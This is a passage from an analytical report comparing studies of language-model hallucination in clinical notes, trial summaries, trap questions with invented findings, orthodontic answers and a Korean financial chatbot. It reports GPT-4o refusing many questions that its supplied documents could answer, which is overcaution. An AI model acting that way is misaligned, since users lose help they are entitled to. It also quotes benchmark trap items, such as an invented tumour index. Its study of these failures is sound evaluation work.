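The best-performing prompts used a detailed clinical template. Switching from one template to a more detailed one cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1, though the drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. The researchers also seem to have reused the same consultations while revising their prompts, so the improvement might be smaller on new consultations.

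Asgari and colleagues say that their refinements brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. Earlier research estimated that human-written notes average at least one error and four omissions. The 450 model-written notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, which is encouraging, but different reviewers produced the two sets of figures. A fairer test would have the same clinicians grade both kinds of note without knowing the source of each.

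#### Clinical trial summaries

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports a much worse result from July 2026 on what looks like a similar task. (This is a different Williams from the one who studied New York's court rules.) GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the registry records of 200 completed clinical trials, most of them in cancer. For each trial, each model wrote one summary for doctors, one for patients and one for insurers and other payers, for a total of 1,800. The models were told to use only the record.

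One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average was 1.55, for avoiding unsupported claims, so between 45% and 73% of the summaries got the worst score on that quality. The average for numerical accuracy was 2.29, so at least a third had some fault in their numbers.

These figures can't be compared directly with 1.47%, because they are shares of whole summaries rather than sentences. An unsupported claim can also be true, for instance if a model correctly explains how a drug works but the trial record doesn't include that explanation. A wrong number is more serious, especially in a summary that an insurer uses to decide whether to pay for a drug.

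Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries automatically, using a small model that estimates how strongly the record supports each sentence. On the 51 summaries with human scores, this measure had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. When Williams added abstracts of related papers to the prompts, the automatic score rose by 0.0125, a statistically significant increase ($p<0.0001$). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, and this measure can't show whether the models made fewer unsupported claims.

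### Answering from a textbook

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (March 2026) gave LLaMA-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, passages from public-domain medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each one. Medically trained annotators checked the pairs against the passages and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 (19.7%), even though the model had been given the relevant passage each time.

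This rate isn't the chance that a doctor's question would get a false answer. The model also wrote the questions, so some of the faults may lie in them. The definition of hallucination was also very broad and included answers that were irrelevant or didn't follow the instructions. Annotators raised 1,102 flags in total, some for disputed facts and some for other problems, so nearly every complaint seems to have counted as a hallucination.

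The paper also reports that 98.8% of the answers got the highest rating for "plausibility", which annotators judged by how relevant each item was to general practice. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that false answers almost always look convincing, because an answer can be on a relevant subject and still look wrong to a doctor.

In a second experiment, Colelough and colleagues asked other models the checked questions. They report that the hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for models with one billion parameters to 9.3% for those with 70 billion. It is unclear which model the 27.1% figure describes, since the six outside models they name all have at least 10 billion parameters. Clinicians tended to prefer the models that hallucinated less, but the correlation, across only eight models, was just short of statistical significance ($p=0.058$).

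Knowing which kinds of question caused errors may be more useful than knowing the overall rate. Models did worse when a question asked for the opposite of the usual fact, such as which tuberculosis drug is *not* safe for a patient with HIV. Negation also accounted for 56 of the 191 hallucinations in the consultation notes. Questions that required a complete list were hard too. When asked for all the contraindications to metformin, six of the eight models left out real ones or added some that the reference answer didn't support.

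### Resisting traps

The highest rates come from tests where the question contains something false. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. They had physicians check the cases, gave them to six models, and counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

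The hallucination rate averaged 66% over the six models, with a reported range of 50% to 82%. The researchers then repeated the test with a warning in the prompt. Mount Sinai, the New York medical school where many of them work, described the warning in its announcement, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, as a single line saying that the information might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the average to 44%, a reduction of a third, although one of the senior researchers described it as cutting the errors nearly in half. Making the models' output less random didn't help.

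A follow-up on GPT-5 gave a more surprising result. These are the shares of cases in which each OpenAI model accepted or elaborated on the invented detail, as reported in the first study and in Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt designed to reduce hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor with an ordinary prompt and much better with the protective one. It could evidently question most of the invented details, but usually didn't unless the prompt encouraged it. A hospital can add such a warning to every prompt, but a patient using an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to think of it. The hospital should also test the warning on true cases, because it might make the model question genuine but rare findings.

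Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers gave nine models more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions of health rather than in the user's own question.

#### The Medical Hallucination Benchmark

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) introduces the Medical Hallucination Benchmark, a much larger set of misleading test items. Its 4,695 items are either dialogues or reports. The dialogues are conversations with a false or dangerous statement inserted. In one, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, the assistant replies that this may be stress, and the user asks for the best way to rest at home. The reports are real case histories with a misleading question attached. One question asks for the "CRHI" of a patient's tumour, an invented index.

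Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and about four criteria for marking each answer. Sixty licensed physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the traps and criteria, and had Gemini rewrite any that were inadequate. DeepSeek-R1 then marked the answers of six models. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers failed.

| Model | Dialogues | Reports | Combined |
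|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others, which imply that reports make up about 70% of the combined rate.)

Claude 4 Sonnet has the lowest combined rate, 29.1%, but its results were good on dialogues and mediocre on reports. For a company building a chatbot for patients, the dialogue results in the first column matter most. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been slightly better for help with case histories.

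The criteria also cover more than hallucination. The question about the CRHI has three: the answer shouldn't accept the index as standard, shouldn't invent values or uses for it, and should discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that correctly replied that the index doesn't exist but didn't discuss kidney function would fail one of the three criteria and get a hallucination rate of 33% on that item, even though its only possible fault was an omission.

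Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the reports, also wrote the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 marked all the models' answers, including its own. The physicians checked the questions and criteria but not the marking. Small differences between these two models and the others therefore deserve little weight, though this doesn't prove that the ranking is biased.

#### How many of the errors matter

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, September 2026) reports the most extreme figure, with at least one hallucination in 449 of 500 answers (89.8%). Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had no search tools, and 45 of the questions contained an invented element, such as a brace system or treatment protocol that doesn't exist.

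Most of these were citations that an automatic search of two bibliographic databases had not confirmed. Counting a citation only when the search ran properly and found nothing lowered the rate to 74.2%. Some of the citations still counted may have been real, since the databases don't cover every guideline or book. The researchers classified only 65 answers (13.0%) as having an error that could change a patient's treatment.

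The models' rates for any hallucination ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates for clinically important ones ranged only from 10% to 16%, with no significant difference between any two models. A dentist who chose a model by its overall rate would therefore mostly have been selecting for better citations.

The 13% isn't the rate of dangerous answers in ordinary use, because the coding rules made it very hard for an answer to count as clinically important unless the question contained an invented element. Questions with an invented element produced 225 answers, so if all 65 errors came from them, the rate there was 29%. The rules also excluded some answers that could do harm. A program searched for phrases expressing uncertainty, and an answer with one couldn't count as describing a fabricated protocol, even if it went on to explain the protocol in detail.

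Severity also varies by task. In the consultation notes, clinicians marked 44% of hallucinations as major, while Allaf and Ozcan classed about 14% of the hallucinated answers as clinically important. Readers therefore can't convert a published hallucination rate into a rate of harm by assuming that a fixed share of hallucinations is serious.

### Accurate diagnosis despite poor results on traps

Models with such rates can still outperform doctors at diagnosis. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

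Both kinds of result can be true because the evaluations require different abilities. MAI-DxO asked questions and ordered medical tests in simulated cases, and was scored on whether it identified the disease. Doing well takes broad medical knowledge and good choices about what to ask next. In a trap test, the question is deliberately misleading, and the model passes only if it challenges the person asking.

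An accuracy test can also miss a weakness that rarely comes into play. Suppose a system diagnoses 83% of cases correctly when the record is sound, but only 30% when the record contains an invented finding. If 2% of records contain one, its overall accuracy is

$$0.98\times 83\%+0.02\times 30\%\approx 82\%$$

The weakness lowers the system's score by only one point, but it would be very serious for the patients with those records. In practice, the harm depends on how often medical records contain errors that matter and whether the system detects them.

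An answer can also give the correct diagnosis but include false statements, much as ChatGPT Health often gave sound advice on urgency but added clinical details that the patient hadn't given. Such an answer would count as hallucinated under the definitions in most of the medical studies above, even though it would pass a test of final diagnoses.

None of these trap tests included doctors, so the results don't show that doctors resist traps better than models. A physician who saw an unfamiliar test in a patient's notes might look it up, but might also assume that a colleague had ordered it for a good reason. Giving physicians the same 300 cases, with the same time and reference materials as in Microsoft's study, would show whether they resist the traps better.

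The models also differ, since MAI-DxO is a system built for diagnosis, while the trap tests mostly used single replies from general models. None of the models in these trap tests is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues' test of altered medical passages, GPT-5.6 usually kept to its correct answers, but the falsehood was in a document rather than the question. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may resist traps far better than their predecessors, though the result for GPT-5 shows that a newer model isn't always better on an ordinary prompt.

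### A financial service in use

Rates measured on a working service are scarce in medicine and law, but research on finance has produced one. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of hallucination in Korean finance, reports an internal field test of a chatbot that answers from retrieved financial documents. People assessed 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as faulty. The faults included hallucinations, outdated reference documents, mishandled attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and excessive length. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224.

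To estimate the rate for all the answers, the researchers multiplied the share of answers flagged by the share of inspected flags that were hallucinations:

$$\frac{960}{2265}\times\frac{224}{434}\approx 0.424\times 0.516\approx 21.9\%$$

This assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of all 960 flagged answers. If the experts inspected a random sample, the margin of error from sampling is about two points. If they began with the answers that looked worst, the estimate is too high. The calculation also assumes that none of the 1,305 unflagged answers contained a hallucination. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the estimate.

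| Assumption | Hallucinated answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The other 526 flagged answers are like the inspected ones | 495 | 21.9% |
| None of the other 526 is a hallucination | 224 | 9.9% |
| All of the other 526 are hallucinations | 750 | 33.1% |
| The 526 are like the inspected ones, and 5% of the unflagged answers are hallucinations too | about 561 | 24.8% |

The second and third rows are extremes that are very unlikely to be right, but they show how much the estimate depends on answers that the experts didn't inspect. The fourth row is more realistic, because people who review over two thousand answers will miss some errors, especially if the answers read well. It would have taken little work to estimate how many they missed by checking a random sample of a few hundred unflagged answers.

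The confirmed hallucinations fell into five types.

| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added details or opinions that the documents don't support | 82 | 36.6% |
| Answered although the documents didn't contain the answer | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20.1% |
| Didn't address the question | 21 | 9.4% |
| Refused although the documents contained the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

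The last two types aren't false statements, so many other studies wouldn't count them. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to 18.8%. Some answers of the first two types may have been true, since Cho and colleagues tested whether the documents supported an answer, not whether it was right. That standard is reasonable for a bank because it is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers about a loan. Wrong numbers, which people tend to worry about most in finance, made up only 22 of the 224 cases.

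Counting refusals as hallucinations can reverse a comparison between models. Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 404 questions each, with the documents supplied. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, classified 214 of GPT-4o's answers (53%) and 68 of Gemini's (17%) as hallucinations. But 186 of GPT-4o's 214 were refusals to answer questions that it could have answered. Without refusals, GPT-4o's rate was 7% and Gemini's was 16%, so Gemini would be more likely to mislead a customer.

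### Invented figures after financial training

A company might train a model on financial text to reduce such errors, but *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, published in September 2026, describes a case in which this made the model much worse. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. One version trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. Another also trained on 500 finance questions and 2,000 financial arithmetic exercises.

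Each version summarised 240 financial texts. Of these, 80 came from companies' annual reports, and the researchers constructed the other 160. A program checked the summaries for sums of money that weren't in the source text.

| Version | Summaries with an invented sum | Same, for constructed texts with no sums in them |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 0% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 100% |
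| Also trained on financial questions and arithmetic | 90.8% | 100% |

(The abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the tables give 90.8%.)

The right-hand column is the stronger evidence because any sum of money in a summary must be invented when the source contains none. With the annual reports, the program sometimes flagged a figure that the model had copied correctly, and these false alarms explain most of the original model's 5.4%.

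The trained models had evidently memorised stock phrases. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries by the version trained on financial writing, whatever the source was about, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37%. The version with arithmetic training used "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. In one case, the source reported growth of 142%, but the trained models gave figures between 11% and 14%. An analyst might not notice the error, because 11% is an ordinary growth rate for a company.

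Better arithmetic didn't prevent any of this. In a separate test, training on the arithmetic exercises alone raised the share of calculations within 1% of the right answer from zero to 32%. But a model that can calculate a growth rate may still insert one where the source gives no basis for it. The researchers distinguish numerical competence from what they call numerical discipline, which means not stating a figure without evidence.

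They also tested whether the harm came from the extra arithmetic examples or from too much training. A version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone invented sums in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version trained on the same number of mixed examples. This suggests that the content of the examples made the difference. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the version trained only on writing sometimes got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything.

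The training raised the model's scores for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and for identifying risks from 3.6 to 4.4, but its summarisation score fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A bank that tested only the first two tasks would have thought the training a success. The experiment used one small, old model and a modest set of synthetic examples, so it doesn't show that financial training generally has this effect, but it does show that a bank should test the original model alongside the specialised one, on texts that lack the figures a summary would normally include.

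### Are specialised models more credible?

In medicine, general-purpose models did better than medical ones in the available comparison. Yubin Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and four medical models in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* (2025). The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model.

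This is useful to someone choosing between such products, but it doesn't show that medical training makes a model worse. Developers of medical models often start from fairly small open models, while the leading general models are much larger and have had far more training of every kind. To measure the effect of medical training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training, as in the financial study, where the specialised version was clearly worse at summarising.

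Specialised training can still help with obscure facts, as when BloombergGPT correctly named an insurer's chief executive. That advantage has probably shrunk as general models have been trained on more text, and a model with a search engine can look the name up.

A specialised product may also be a general model with access to specialised documents. The closest comparison is the Vals AI test of legal research, where the specialised products' advantage over ChatGPT was their sources. A doctor might benefit in the same way from access to current guidelines and drug labels, which a general chatbot may not find or be able to open. This approach also avoids the risk of damaging the model through further training, although the search can still retrieve the wrong document.

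Specialised training seems to work best when the task is narrow and easy to mark. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to detect hallucinations and unjustified refusals in Korean financial conversations. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. This version learned to write a short rationale that first considered whether the documents contained an answer, while a version trained to give only the verdict reached 82.2%. The researchers created both the training and test conversations by inserting errors into correct answers, so the detector may do less well on the errors that a real chatbot makes. It was weakest at judging refusals, where it was right 75% of the time.
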